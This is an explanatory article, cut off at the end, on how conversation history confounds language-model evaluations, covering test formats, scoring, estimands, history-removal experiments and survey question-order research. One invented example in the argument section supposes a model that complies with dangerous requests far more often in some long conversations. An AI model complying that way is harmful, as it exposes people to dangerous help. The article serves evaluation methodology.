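# How conversation history confounds capability and alignment evaluations of language models

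## How a chat model reads a conversation and how it is usually tested

A language model evaluation tests what a model can do, such as solve a mathematics problem, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it gives way to a user who is wrong. Most evaluations are single-turn tests, which put each question to the model in a new, empty conversation (a turn is one message from the user or the model). Others ask many questions in one fixed order. In ordinary use, people ask, read the reply and ask again, so the model's input already contains a lot of text by the time they reach the question that matters to them. The conversation history is everything before the message of interest, including the developer's standing instructions and the model's own replies. The same question can get a different answer under a different history, so a tester may attribute to the model something that the history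 produced, a mistake statisticians call confounding.

### One text, sent again at every turn

A chat model retains nothing between requests. For each new message, a program such as a chat app or a tester's script sends the model the entire conversation so far, with the new message at the end. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives the same rule. Both companies can also store a conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier text still counts as input, and OpenAI bills for all of it.

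A chat model's entire input is the transcript, in which every message has a role: "system" (or "developer") for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's own replies. OpenAI's interface gives system and developer instructions precedence over the user's and treats assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model". But Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not come from its model Claude. A tester can therefore write a reply the model never gave and add it to the history as an assistant message. Researchers call a history with replies by another model or by the experimenter an off-policy prefix.

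Before the model processes the messages, software joins them into a single string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special marker tokens show where each role's message begins. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and without it, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying. Beneath the roles, a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", and the model's whole task is to continue it. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gives a compact notation for this. With $u$ for the user's messages and $r$ for the model's replies, the context at turn $t$ is

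$$C_t = (u_1, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, u_t).$$

### From the transcript to an answer

Given the transcript, the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_w \exp(z_w/T)}.$$

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the string, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. This process is called sampling, and the number $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", each city is one token, and only three have scores high enough to matter: 4 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Canberra's probability rises to 98.2% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 66.5% at temperature 2. As the temperature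 approaches zero, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%, so the same transcript gives, in principle, the same reply each time.

Temperature only stretches or flattens the scores. The scores depend on the transcript, and the history can influence the reply only through them. The invented question about Australia shows which parts of the transcript can vary. When the question is asked alone, the model receives a marker that opens the system message, a short instruction, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Two other versions have the same beginning and end.

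| Part of the string | Asked alone | After ten unrelated questions | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | System marker, "You are a helpful assistant." | The same | The same |
| Middle | Nothing | User marker, "How long does a hard-boiled egg take?", assistant marker, "About ten minutes.", then nine more such pairs | User marker, "What is the capital of Australia?", assistant marker, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." |
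| End | User marker, "What is the capital of Australia?", assistant marker | The same | The same |

A benchmark that stores only questions and correct answers would have one entry for all three versions. But the model receives three different strings and computes a separate set of probabilities for each. In the version with the wrong answer, the model may have sampled "Sydney" itself or the tester may have written it, and the visible tokens are the same in both cases.

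When a model reasons before it answers, a genuine earlier reply may come with hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the context by default, while for many older ones the interface removes it. Two models given the same visible conversation can therefore have different histories in their context.

### What products do with old turns

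The transcript can grow only until it fills the context window, which is the largest number of tokens that one request can hold, including the input, any reasoning and the reply. The window is one million tokens for Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 200,000 for some older Claude models. Shortening a conversation can help long before it reaches that limit, because every resent token costs money and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context fills.

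Chat products deal with this in several ways. Some drop the oldest turns first. Others replace the early part of the conversation with a summary, which developers call compaction. Şenol has an example that makes the difference plain. In turn 7 of a long dialogue the user reports that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, and in turn 8 asks how many crates of it the warehouse now holds. With the full transcript, the model receives every earlier message and every earlier reply of its own, right or wrong. With a summary of the current state, it receives one line of stock figures and the question. (In Şenol's experiment a separate program computes that line exactly; a summary by a language model in a commercial product offers no such guarantee.)

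Products also add text that the user did not write. In Anthropic's illustration of a session with its programming tool Claude Code, the context starts with a system prompt of 4,200 tokens, followed by 680 tokens of notes that the model saved in previous sessions and by details of the user's machine, all before the user types anything. A "new conversation" in a product may therefore already contain thousands of tokens, whereas a tester who calls the model directly can start with an empty context.

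### Four ways to put the questions

The single-turn test is the simplest format. *MindShift* (2025), which gives psychological test statements to language models, presents each statement on its own so that earlier responses cannot influence later ones. Question order then has no effect, and every model receives the same text. A single-turn test can still include a conversation history, however. The lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks, can put solved examples before the question. When chat formatting is on, it presents these examples as earlier user questions and assistant replies unless the tester turns this off. With five solved examples, the test question becomes the sixth in a conversation where every previous reply was correct.

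A deeper objection to the format is that many real messages make no sense alone. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a user asks for a light travel laptop, then sets a limit of $900 and asks for good Linux support, and finally writes "Not that one. Which is better?" The last message mentions neither a laptop nor a budget. Benchmark designers can avoid this problem by choosing questions that stand on their own, but then they test only a selected kind of question.

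Researchers often give a model a whole questionnaire on values or personality in one conversation. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, a software package for such work, distinguish two ways of doing this. In a sequential presentation, the program asks one question at a time and keeps all earlier questions and replies in the transcript. In a battery, it lists every question in one message and the model answers them together. When Llama-3.3-70B answered 16 questions in the role of one survey respondent, the input came to 4,288 tokens with a separate conversation for each question, 8,216 sequentially and 723 as a battery. The sequential total is highest because the program resends all earlier exchanges with each new question, which over 16 questions adds up to 0 + 1 + … + 15 = 120 exchanges of about 33 tokens each. A battery uses the fewest tokens, but *Large Language Models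 as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model with a small context window may lose part of the prompt and that individual items may get less attention.

Many researchers keep the questionnaire's printed order. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gives every model the same items in the same forward sequence. This treats the models equally, but it does not remove the influence of earlier items that stay in the transcript. When a study compares questionnaire answers with behaviour, it also matters whether both are collected in the same session. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) runs the two in one message thread and also as independent requests. The model's description of itself is part of the input for the behavioural task only in the shared thread.

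A scripted conversation, the third format, fixes several turns in advance. The tester may take a complete log, with somebody else's replies in the assistant role, and score only the model's response to the last message. Every model then faces the same history, but Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *One Battle After Another* that in a real dialogue the model's earlier responses steer the conversation. Alternatively, the tester fixes only the user's messages and lets the model write its own replies in between, as in the benchmark MT-Bench. The history is then partly the model's own work, but the user's messages don't change in response to it. A scripted "Not that one" is sent even if the model has recommended nothing. *SimulatorArena* (2025) finds conversations with pre-written user messages unnatural and shallow.

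Test scripts that change an early turn and rerun the rest of the conversation have become harder to use on some of the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 fails if the developer alters an earlier message and then sends back the reasoning that followed it. The tester can drop that reasoning and continue, but the history then differs from the original in both the altered message and the missing reasoning.

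In the fourth format, a second language model plays the user. The tester gives this simulated user a goal or a personality, and the two models converse. Unlike scripted messages, the simulated user's messages respond to what the tested model wrote, but the tester has less control over the conversation. Jia and colleagues warn that such conversations can diverge from one another and that the simulator adds its own biases. In their benchmark, EvolIF, a program determines what the user wants at each turn and a language model puts it into words. The benchmark also ends a conversation after a run of failures, three by default. Successful models therefore go on to longer and more demanding conversations than weak ones, so the histories differ between models by design. *SimulatorArena* examines whether simulated users are good stand-ins for real people.

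### How testers score the answers

When a question has a short correct answer, a program can compare the reply with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source evaluation framework, offers several rules for this, and the choice between them matters more once there is a history. If the Australian question follows a wrong answer, the model might reply, "I made a mistake: it is Canberra, not Sydney." This reply passes under the rule listed as "includes" in the Institute's *Standard Scorers*, because it contains the target word, but fails under "match", which by default looks for the target at the end. If asked the question alone, the same model might have written "Canberra" and passed both. The scoring rule can therefore produce a history effect, meaning a difference in score on the same question under two histories, even when the model's knowledge is the same in both.

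When answers vary too much for a program to compare, testers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's reply. In Inspect, the judge's prompt includes a criterion, such as the UK AI Security Institute's example that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. A judge could easily grade the apology about Canberra. In a long conversation, the tester must also decide how much of the transcript to show the judge, since a reply such as "the second one, as before" is impossible to grade without the earlier turns. Benchmarks with varied conversations tend to use judges because it is hard to write down a correct answer for a dialogue that can take many courses. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) treats the reliability of these judges as an open question and avoids the problem by building long conversations from single-turn tasks whose answers a program can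 check.

The remaining method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers instead of a written reply. *JET* (2026) supplies the text of each candidate answer and records the probability of every token in it, given the question and the preceding tokens. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. With multiple-choice questions, the first token is often enough. Suppose Canberra is option B, and the model assigns 60% to "B", 20% to the other option letters and 20% to other tokens, such as "The". The raw probability of B is then 60%, and rescaling the option letters to add up to 100% raises it to 75%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes both figures, and conversation history could easily change one without changing the other. For example, ten earlier replies in full sentences might make the model more likely to start with "The", which would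 lower the raw probability and leave the rescaled one unchanged. Neither figure describes the final answer of a model that writes out its reasoning first.

Token probabilities can reveal small effects of conversation history that a handful of sampled answers would miss, but some leading models no longer provide them. OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 2026 states that GPT-6 Astra returns no token probabilities and accepts no custom temperature. Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2. That model also rejects an older way to get a single-letter answer, in which the tester writes the start of the reply and the model supplies the next token. Without these options, testers have to send the same transcript many times and count the answers. If the true rate of correct answers is 87%, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 25 repetitions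 and about 3 with 100.

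## When history confounds a comparison and when it limits generalisation

Sending a model the same transcript a hundred times gives a precise score, but only for that transcript. The score may not hold for the conversations people have with the model, and it may not be comparable with another model's score if that model received a different transcript. To tell these problems apart, a tester first has to state the estimand, which is the exact quantity the test should estimate.

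### What a test can estimate

Let $Y(m, q, h)$ be the score of model $m$ on question $q$ after history $h$, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sampling makes the score vary from run to run, so the definitions use its expected value, $\mathbb{E}$. With $\varnothing$ for a history that has no earlier turns, a single-turn test estimates the empty-history score

$$S_\varnothing(m) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,[\,Y(m, q, \varnothing)\,],$$

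which is an average over questions like those in the benchmark. The deployed average is

$$S_{\text{use}}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,h)\,\sim\,\text{use}(m)}\,[\,Y(m, q, h)\,],$$

where questions and histories come in the pairs that occur in real use. They have to come in pairs because a message such as "Which is better?" makes sense only after certain histories. The pairs also depend on the model, since its own replies are part of the history. In the same notation, the history effect on a question is

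$$\Delta(m, q; h, h') = \mathbb{E}[Y(m, q, h)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(m, q, h')].$$

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks testers to be equally explicit about which questions their results cover. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has the larger uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in general. But even generalized accuracy on a single-turn benchmark only describes performance without conversation history, because similar questions in the same format have no earlier turns either.

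*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) defines a model's average value as $\mathbb{E}[Y(\text{do}(A=a))]$, the average outcome if everyone in the target population were given model $a$, including people who would have picked another. A company choosing a model for all its customers needs this average. The paper distinguishes it from the model's value in a particular context, which is what a user eight messages into a debugging session needs.

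An invented example shows how far a model's score with an empty history can be from its average score in deployment. Suppose that 70% of real questions follow earlier turns, and that these are as difficult as the questions that open a conversation.

| Model | Empty history | After earlier turns | Average history effect | Deployed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | −30 points | 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69.0% |
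| B | 84% | 76% | −8 points | 0.3 × 84 + 0.7 × 76 = 78.4% |

Model A leads by 6 points in a single-turn test and trails by 9.4 points in use. It trails by 16 points on questions that follow earlier turns. If those questions are a share $s$ of the total, A's lead in use is $6(1-s) - 16s = 6 - 22s$ points, which turns negative once $s$ exceeds 27%. A could therefore be the right choice for a product whose users mostly ask a single question, but it would be the wrong choice for one built for long conversations.

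### The same unrepresentative history for every model

The comparison in the example was fair to model B. Both models were given the same questions with no earlier conversation, and A did better. That result is sound for the conditions of the test but may not carry over to the target population. In the terms that *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) uses for medical and social studies, the comparison has internal validity but may lack external validity.

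If earlier turns lowered every model's score by the same amount, the difference between any two models' scores would stay the same. The difference changes when the history lowers some models' scores more than others, which is an interaction between model and history. Educational testing has long had the same difficulty with essays. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls it "the problem of one". When all students write on a single essay prompt, their scores mix general writing ability with how well that prompt happens to suit each student, and the data contain no information about other prompts.

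Brennan shows what this does to reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students. Let $\sigma^2_p$ be the variance in general ability, $\sigma^2_{pz}$ the variance from the match between student and prompt, and $\sigma^2_e$ the remaining error. A study with one prompt yields the left-hand value, although the examiner wants the right-hand one:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pz}}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pz} + \sigma^2_e} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pz} + \sigma^2_e}.$$

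With invented variances of 4, 3 and 1, the apparent reliability is 0.875 and the intended one is 0.5. The same arithmetic applies with models in place of students and histories in place of prompts. A leaderboard can rank models in almost the same order when rerun with new questions, even though much of the difference between them exists only in empty conversations. Larger samples and repeated studies do not help if they all use the same condition. According to Brennan, a smaller additional study that gives the same students at least two prompts can approximately separate the two variances. For language models, this means running some of the questions after at least one other history.

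Brennan counts the problem of one as a form of confounding, because general ability and the match with the prompt are inseparable in the data. Causal inference usually defines confounding more narrowly. In that sense, a comparison of two models in empty conversations is not confounded, since history is the same for both, but the result may not generalise. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, give formal rules for deciding when an experimental result can be applied to a new population and which experimental and observational findings must be combined to do so. In the invented example, the scores after earlier turns would come from an experiment and the 70% figure from usage records.

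### A history that changes with the thing compared

Confounding in the narrower sense arises when history varies together with whatever the tester wants to compare. Suppose a test asks a model 50 questions about medicine and then 50 about itself, always in that order and in one conversation. The model answers honestly 95% of the time on medicine and 80% of the time about itself. The 15-point gap combines the effect of the topic with the effect of the 50 earlier exchanges, and either could account for all of it, so the tester can't conclude that the model is less honest about itself. Running the test a thousand times in the same order would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't separate the two effects.

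Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. If a tester runs one model through a product that adds thousands of tokens of instructions and another through a bare interface, the difference in scores may come from the instructions. Records of real use have a further problem because users choose their models. If programmers with hard bugs prefer model A, its average score in the records will be lower for a reason unrelated to its ability.

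When each model answers within a transcript containing its own earlier replies, whether history confounds the comparison depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Suppose model A fixes the sixth bug of a session in 80% of its conversations and model B in 60% of its own, but B would also reach 80% if it took over A's conversations after the fifth bug. The 20-point difference then comes entirely from the earlier replies. A company choosing a programming assistant should count the whole difference, since its customers will get B's earlier replies too. For a researcher who wants to know how well each model handles a sixth request, those replies confound the comparison.

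Replay can partly separate the two quantities. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) takes completed conversations and changes the assistant's side of the history, but keeps the user's messages the same. As the paper defines them, the resulting effects exclude any influence through the user, who might have written something different after a different reply.

### Questions that need their history

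Removing the turns before "Not that one. Which is better?" changes the question as well as the history. The message alone has no correct answer, and the best any model can do is ask what the user means. The drop in score reflects missing information, and it would occur even in a model whose answers to complete questions never varied with earlier turns.

Tannenbaum's *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, published in July 2026, estimates how often people spread a request over several messages. The study covers 670 conversations from a private commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between participants in many countries and various models. It uses fixed word rules to detect nine kinds of detail, including budget, location, required features, corrections and requests for evidence. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, at least one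 kind of detail appeared in an earlier message but not in the final one. Among conversations where the rules found any detail, the final message contained every kind found in the conversation about 26% of the time in both collections.

Longer conversations more often had a kind of detail that appeared only in the history: 36.5% of commercial conversations with two user messages did, and 72.2% of those with five or more. The rules detect wording, not whether a detail was still needed, so some of the missing details may have been obsolete by the end. Tannenbaum also found that the final message contained only about a third of the distinct words the user had written, but this is roughly what one would expect from its length alone.

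Many later messages in a conversation stand on their own. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5 classify user messages after the first one in real conversations of five to ten exchanges. It labelled 36.4% as new, self-contained requests, such as how to call one function inside another in Python. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% referred back to earlier turns without giving concrete feedback. Researchers can measure the effect of history cleanly only on the self-contained requests, because these are still complete when the earlier turns are removed.

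### Removing the history from 180 real conversations

The July study did not rerun any messages. In August, *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reran the final user message from each of 180 English conversations, 90 from the commercial collection and 90 from PRISM. GPT-5.4-mini answered each message three times, once with the full conversation, once with no history, and once with a summary of the history in at most 160 words. The same model wrote the summaries without seeing the final message, so it could not tailor them to the question. Tannenbaum fixed the design and the analysis before generating any answers.

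GPT-5.5 then read the full conversation and the three answers, which were randomly labelled, and judged whether two answers differed materially, meaning in a way that could change what the user does. Material differences included a different recommendation, factual conclusion or work product, a broken constraint, and a request for clarification in place of an answer. Differences in wording, tone or amount of detail did not count. The results below are weighted to represent the 1,928 eligible conversations.

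| Compared with the full-history answer | No history | Summary of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Materially different answers | 44.7% (95% CI 33.8 to 56.1) | 30.8% (95% CI 20.2 to 42.1) |
| Mean satisfaction score, 0 to 4 (full history: 3.80) | 3.31 | 3.78 |

The judge found a changed recommendation or conclusion in 26.7% of the comparisons between full and no history, a change in clarification or refusal in 14.4%, and a change in compliance with the user's constraints in 10.6%. Removing the history changed 68.5% of answers in the commercial collection but 35.4% in PRISM. The overall rate of 44.7% therefore depends heavily on the mix of conversations, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in another product.

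The headline rate also includes an unknown amount of chance variation, because the model produced only one answer per condition and two samples from the same full conversation can recommend different laptops. If they differed in 25% of cases, for example, the history would explain much less than 44.7%, and most of the 30.8% that remained with a summary could be sampling variation. Tannenbaum did not measure how often such samples differ and lists the single sample among the study's limitations.

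This objection applies less to two findings. The full history gave the better-rated answer in 36.2% of cases and the worse one in 6.0%, whereas chance should raise satisfaction about as often as it lowers it. The summary also reduced the rate of material differences by 13.9 points (95% CI 4.9 to 24.1), although both rates contain chance variation. The earlier turns clearly held information needed for the answers. The study cannot show how much they also influenced answers for which the model already had all the information, because removing the history removes both the information and any other influence.

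No human checked GPT-5.5's decisions, though when it judged 48 cases again with the labels in a different order, it reached the same verdict on full versus no history 91.7% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini received the full conversation as quoted text inside a research instruction, whereas a chat product would have given it the earlier replies in the assistant role. The model is also small, predates the GPT-6 generation, and ran with reasoning switched off. Tannenbaum is affiliated with Aiso, a commercial firm, and may have a business interest in the result, since the paper discusses the consequences for services that track which brands AI answers cite. The commercial conversations are not public, so outsiders can examine only the PRISM half from its source.

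### The history policy is part of what is tested

The summary condition resembles what many products do in long conversations. Let $\pi$ be the product's history policy, the rule that turns the stored transcript into the text the model receives. The user's experience depends on $Y(m, q, \pi(h))$, so a developer who changes $\pi$ can change the deployed average without changing the model. Tannenbaum concludes that a test should use the same policy as the product, because a test with a different policy estimates the behaviour of "a different system".

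Some policies for shortening history preserve answer quality well. Huang and colleagues compared full histories with shortened ones for Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2, using 350 real conversations and GPT-5 as the judge. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary gave answers of comparable quality for three of the four models, and so did keeping only the latest exchange. They counted a small deficit in win rate as comparable. Deleting the whole history was clearly worse for all four. Answers can still differ when their average quality is similar. In Tannenbaum's experiment, the summary nearly closed the gap in satisfaction, but almost a third of the answers still differed materially from those with the full history.

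Policies can also differ in their treatment of hidden reasoning. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, describe services that route requests between providers and delete the reasoning from earlier turns on the way. They simulated this on multi-turn tasks with software tools, keeping every earlier action and result and deleting only the reasoning behind them. Six of the eight models, among them Qwen3-32B, changed by less than 4 percentage points. Baichuan-M2-32B and GLM-Z1-9B-0414 lost far more. Both ran on the same pool of 200 tasks as Ling-mini-2.0, one of the six that barely changed:

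| Model | Success with earlier reasoning | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B-0414 | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |

Changing only the policy completely reverses the order of the three models. If a benchmark reported the model but not the policy, readers could not tell which column applies. These are open models of modest size, so the figures are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would respond to the same deletion.

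### The argument against relying on single-turn scores

With these quantities in place, the case against reading single-turn scores as estimates of behaviour in use has four premises:

1. People use test scores to predict how well a model will perform in use, or which of two models will perform better.
2. In use, many questions follow earlier turns.
3. Earlier turns change average scores, and by different amounts for different models.
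4. A single-turn test contains no observations of the model after earlier turns.

A single-turn score therefore can't be used to estimate a model's average score in deployment or how models rank in use, unless the tester adds an assumption about how history affects scores. The estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. If 70% of questions follow earlier turns and nothing is known about the scores on them, a single-turn score of 90% is compatible with any deployed average from 27% to 97%.

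The second premise is hard to dispute for chat products. Li and colleagues cite a count of 94,000 shared ChatGPT conversations in which 73% of interactions had several turns, although people may prefer to share their longer conversations. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is plainly true of requests that need their history but has to be tested separately for complete questions. Some evidence favours the single-turn test. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 handled new, self-contained requests about equally well with and without the earlier assistant replies. That comparison kept the user's earlier messages and measured general quality, so it does not show whether a single-turn test is enough for honesty or stated values.

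Defenders of single-turn tests can reject the first premise and say that such tests measure capability, not habits. If capability means the best score a model can reach under any history, then its score in an empty conversation is a lower limit on its capability. Model B's 84% does not rule out 95% after a helpful introduction, so even a ranking by capability does not follow from the table. A lower limit is also not enough for tests of dangerous capabilities, which need an upper limit above all. Handling a conversation may also be a capability in its own right. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's answers in conversations with its answers to equivalent single-turn prompts, and treats the difference as a separate dimension of ability. The defenders' reply does not apply to honesty, sycophancy and similar traits, because these are habits by definition.

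History effects average to zero only if gains and losses happen to balance over the conversations in real use. Adding more single-turn questions reduces random error, but it can't establish that balance. Even if the effects do balance, the average can hide much worse behaviour in some conversations. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when there is no conversation history. In use, it refuses 99.9% of them in 91% of conversations and 90% in the remaining 9%. Its average refusal rate is still about 99%, but in the remaining 9% of conversations it complies with dangerous requests at ten times the rate measured in the test.

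The most practical defence concedes that scores shift and holds that rankings survive. This is an empirical claim, and the experiments that rerun conversations with different assistant replies bear on it directly. What it requires is easy to state. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the points that two models lose after earlier turns, A's lead survives when

$$S_\varnothing(A) - S_\varnothing(B) > s\,(L_A - L_B).$$

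In the invented example the right-hand side is 0.7 × (30 − 8) = 15.4 points, so a lead of 20 points would have survived, but the lead of 6 did not. With the same share of later questions, a lead of 2 points disappears once history lowers the leader's score by 3 points more than its rival's. Large gaps on a single-turn leaderboard are therefore much more likely than small ones to persist in multi-turn conversations. Even a stable ranking doesn't help a developer who must keep a failure rate below a fixed limit, because the best model may still exceed that limit once conversations grow long.

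## What survey research found about question order

Since the 1940s, survey researchers have measured how earlier questions affect later answers. Their main tool is the split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly divide a sample in two and ask both halves the same questions, changing only the order. Because the division is random, the comparison is not confounded. If the halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, there is an order effect, meaning that the answers to a question depend on which questions came before it. Researchers have repeated some of these experiments in a dozen countries, which lets them check whether rankings stay the same when scores shift.

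### The classic experiments

In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send news home. The share who said yes was 37% when this question came first and 73% when it followed a question about whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) links such jumps to a norm of evenhandedness, in which people who have just claimed a right for their own side find it awkward to deny it to the other.

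The same norm can lower support. In *Conditional Order Effects*, Smith (1982) split the results of a later run of the experiment by whether people would admit Russian reporters. Among those who would not, 40% wanted Russia to admit Americans when asked about the Americans first, but only 22% did when asked about them second. Almost all of those who would admit the Russians wanted Russia to admit Americans, in either order. Carryover, the influence of one question and its answer on a later answer, therefore depended on having refused the Russians. However, the order also changed how many people refused the Russians (74 of 174 in one order, 40 of 170 in the other), so the two groups of refusers may differ in other ways, and comparing them is not a clean experiment.

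Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that the order of two questions about abortion affected the answers to only one of them. In 1979, they asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, and 60.7% of respondents said yes when this question came first. When it followed a question about abortion where there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, 48.1% said yes. Support for abortion in the case of a birth defect was nearly the same in either order, at 84.0% when that question came first and 83.0% when it came second.

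A Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans in September 1997 asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore, then president and vice-president, were honest and trustworthy. Clinton was rated honest and trustworthy by 50% of respondents when the poll asked about him first and 57% when it asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% first and 60% second. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) points out that Gore's lead was 18 points in the answers given first and 3 points in the answers given second. A pollster who always asked in one order would have found a lead of 10 points (Clinton first) or 11 (Gore first), and could not have detected the order effect from those results.

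### How an earlier question changes a later answer

Psychologists often explain these results with a model from *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski. A respondent works out what the question means (comprehension), recalls relevant facts and feelings (retrieval), combines them into an opinion (judgement), and fits that opinion to the available options, perhaps after deciding how much to reveal (reporting). An earlier question can affect each stage.

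At the comprehension stage, earlier questions affect how people interpret later ones. Smith's example is a survey that asks for the brand of your washing machine, television and fridge, and then what kind of car you own. Most people will then name a model, whereas more people would answer "a van" or "a convertible" if asked only about the car.

When people search their memory for an answer, whatever they have just thought about comes to mind more easily. This tends to make the later answer more similar to the earlier one, an effect called assimilation. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 88% of Americans who had just rated George W. Bush's performance as president were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

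People often judge one thing by comparing it with another, and this can push a later answer away from an earlier one. This effect is called contrast. Stark and colleagues compare it to lifting weights, where a medium-weight block seems light to someone who has just put down a very heavy one. Similarly, wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason for an abortion right after a question about a serious birth defect.

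People may adjust the answer they report to agree with what they have already said. The reporter experiment is the standard example. Smith mentions another, in which respondents first faced several hard knowledge questions that most could not answer. They then reported less interest in the topic, although discussing a topic usually raises reported interest.

### When people assimilate and when they contrast

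Because these mechanisms can work against each other, the same pair of questions can produce opposite effects. Schuman and Presser asked married Americans how happy they were with their marriage and with life in general. 52.4% said they were very happy in general when that question came first, and 38.1% when it followed the marriage question, even though well over 60% described their marriages as very happy. Smith analysed a different national survey and found the reverse. Among people with very happy marriages, 56.1% were very happy in general when the marriage question came first, and 47.5% when it came second.

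Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, proposed that the outcome depends on whether respondents think the two questions belong together. Their explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation try to be informative and avoid repeating themselves. If someone asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?", the second question seems to be about the children, since you have already reported on your wife. If the first question is "How is your work?", the second seems to include her. On this account, two questions that seem unrelated should produce assimilation, because the earlier topic is still on the respondent's mind. If the questions seem to be part of one conversation, respondents should leave out what they have already said.

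To test this, Strack and colleagues gave 180 University of Illinois students a 15-item questionnaire. One item asked how happy they were with their dating and another how happy they were with life in general, both on an 11-point scale. The researchers measured how closely the two answers were related using the correlation $r$, which is 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one.

| Presentation | Correlation between dating and general happiness |
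|---|---|
| General question first | 0.16 |
| Dating question first, at the bottom of the previous page | 0.55 |
| Dating question first, with an introduction that announced both | 0.26 |

When the dating question came first with no introduction, students apparently judged their lives largely by their dating. One introductory sentence presenting the questions as two areas of life removed most of this effect. Average happiness ratings did not change significantly in any condition. A researcher who compared only averages would have concluded that order made no difference, even though it had changed what the general question measured.

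Later results are mixed. *Priming and communication*, the published version of this work, covers 360 undergraduates and again attributes the result to Grice's norms. In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai found the same pattern with marriage and life satisfaction in Germany. The correlation was 0.32 with the general question first, 0.67 with the marriage question first and 0.18 with a joint introduction. But when the Many Labs 2 project repeated the comparison between the two orders in 2018 with several thousand people around the world, the correlation was slightly lower when the specific question came first. The conversational norm is still a plausible reason for contrast, but the large rise in the early studies is not reliable enough to expect in a new group of respondents.

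The abortion result has also been hard to explain. Schuman and Presser suggested that respondents "subtract" birth defects from the general question after answering about them separately, which would follow from the same norm against repetition. That should lower support only among people who accept a birth defect as a reason for abortion, since the others have nothing to subtract. But Smith found that support fell by 13.1 points among those who accepted it and by 12.8 among those who rejected it. In another study, George Bishop and colleagues asked respondents to explain their answers to the general question, and none mentioned birth defects.

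Contrast fits Smith's figures better, because even someone who opposes both abortions can see that one has the stronger justification. Stark and colleagues found a problem with this explanation too. Danes, Norwegians and Swedes supported the two kinds of abortion about equally when each question came first, so there was little to contrast, yet the earlier question still lowered support by 3 to 11 points. Smith also suggests that the question about a defect may make people read the general one as excluding every special circumstance. This would affect respondents whatever their view, and it could apply in Scandinavia as well. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, even though this is one of the most frequently repeated order effects in the literature.

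### Moore's four patterns

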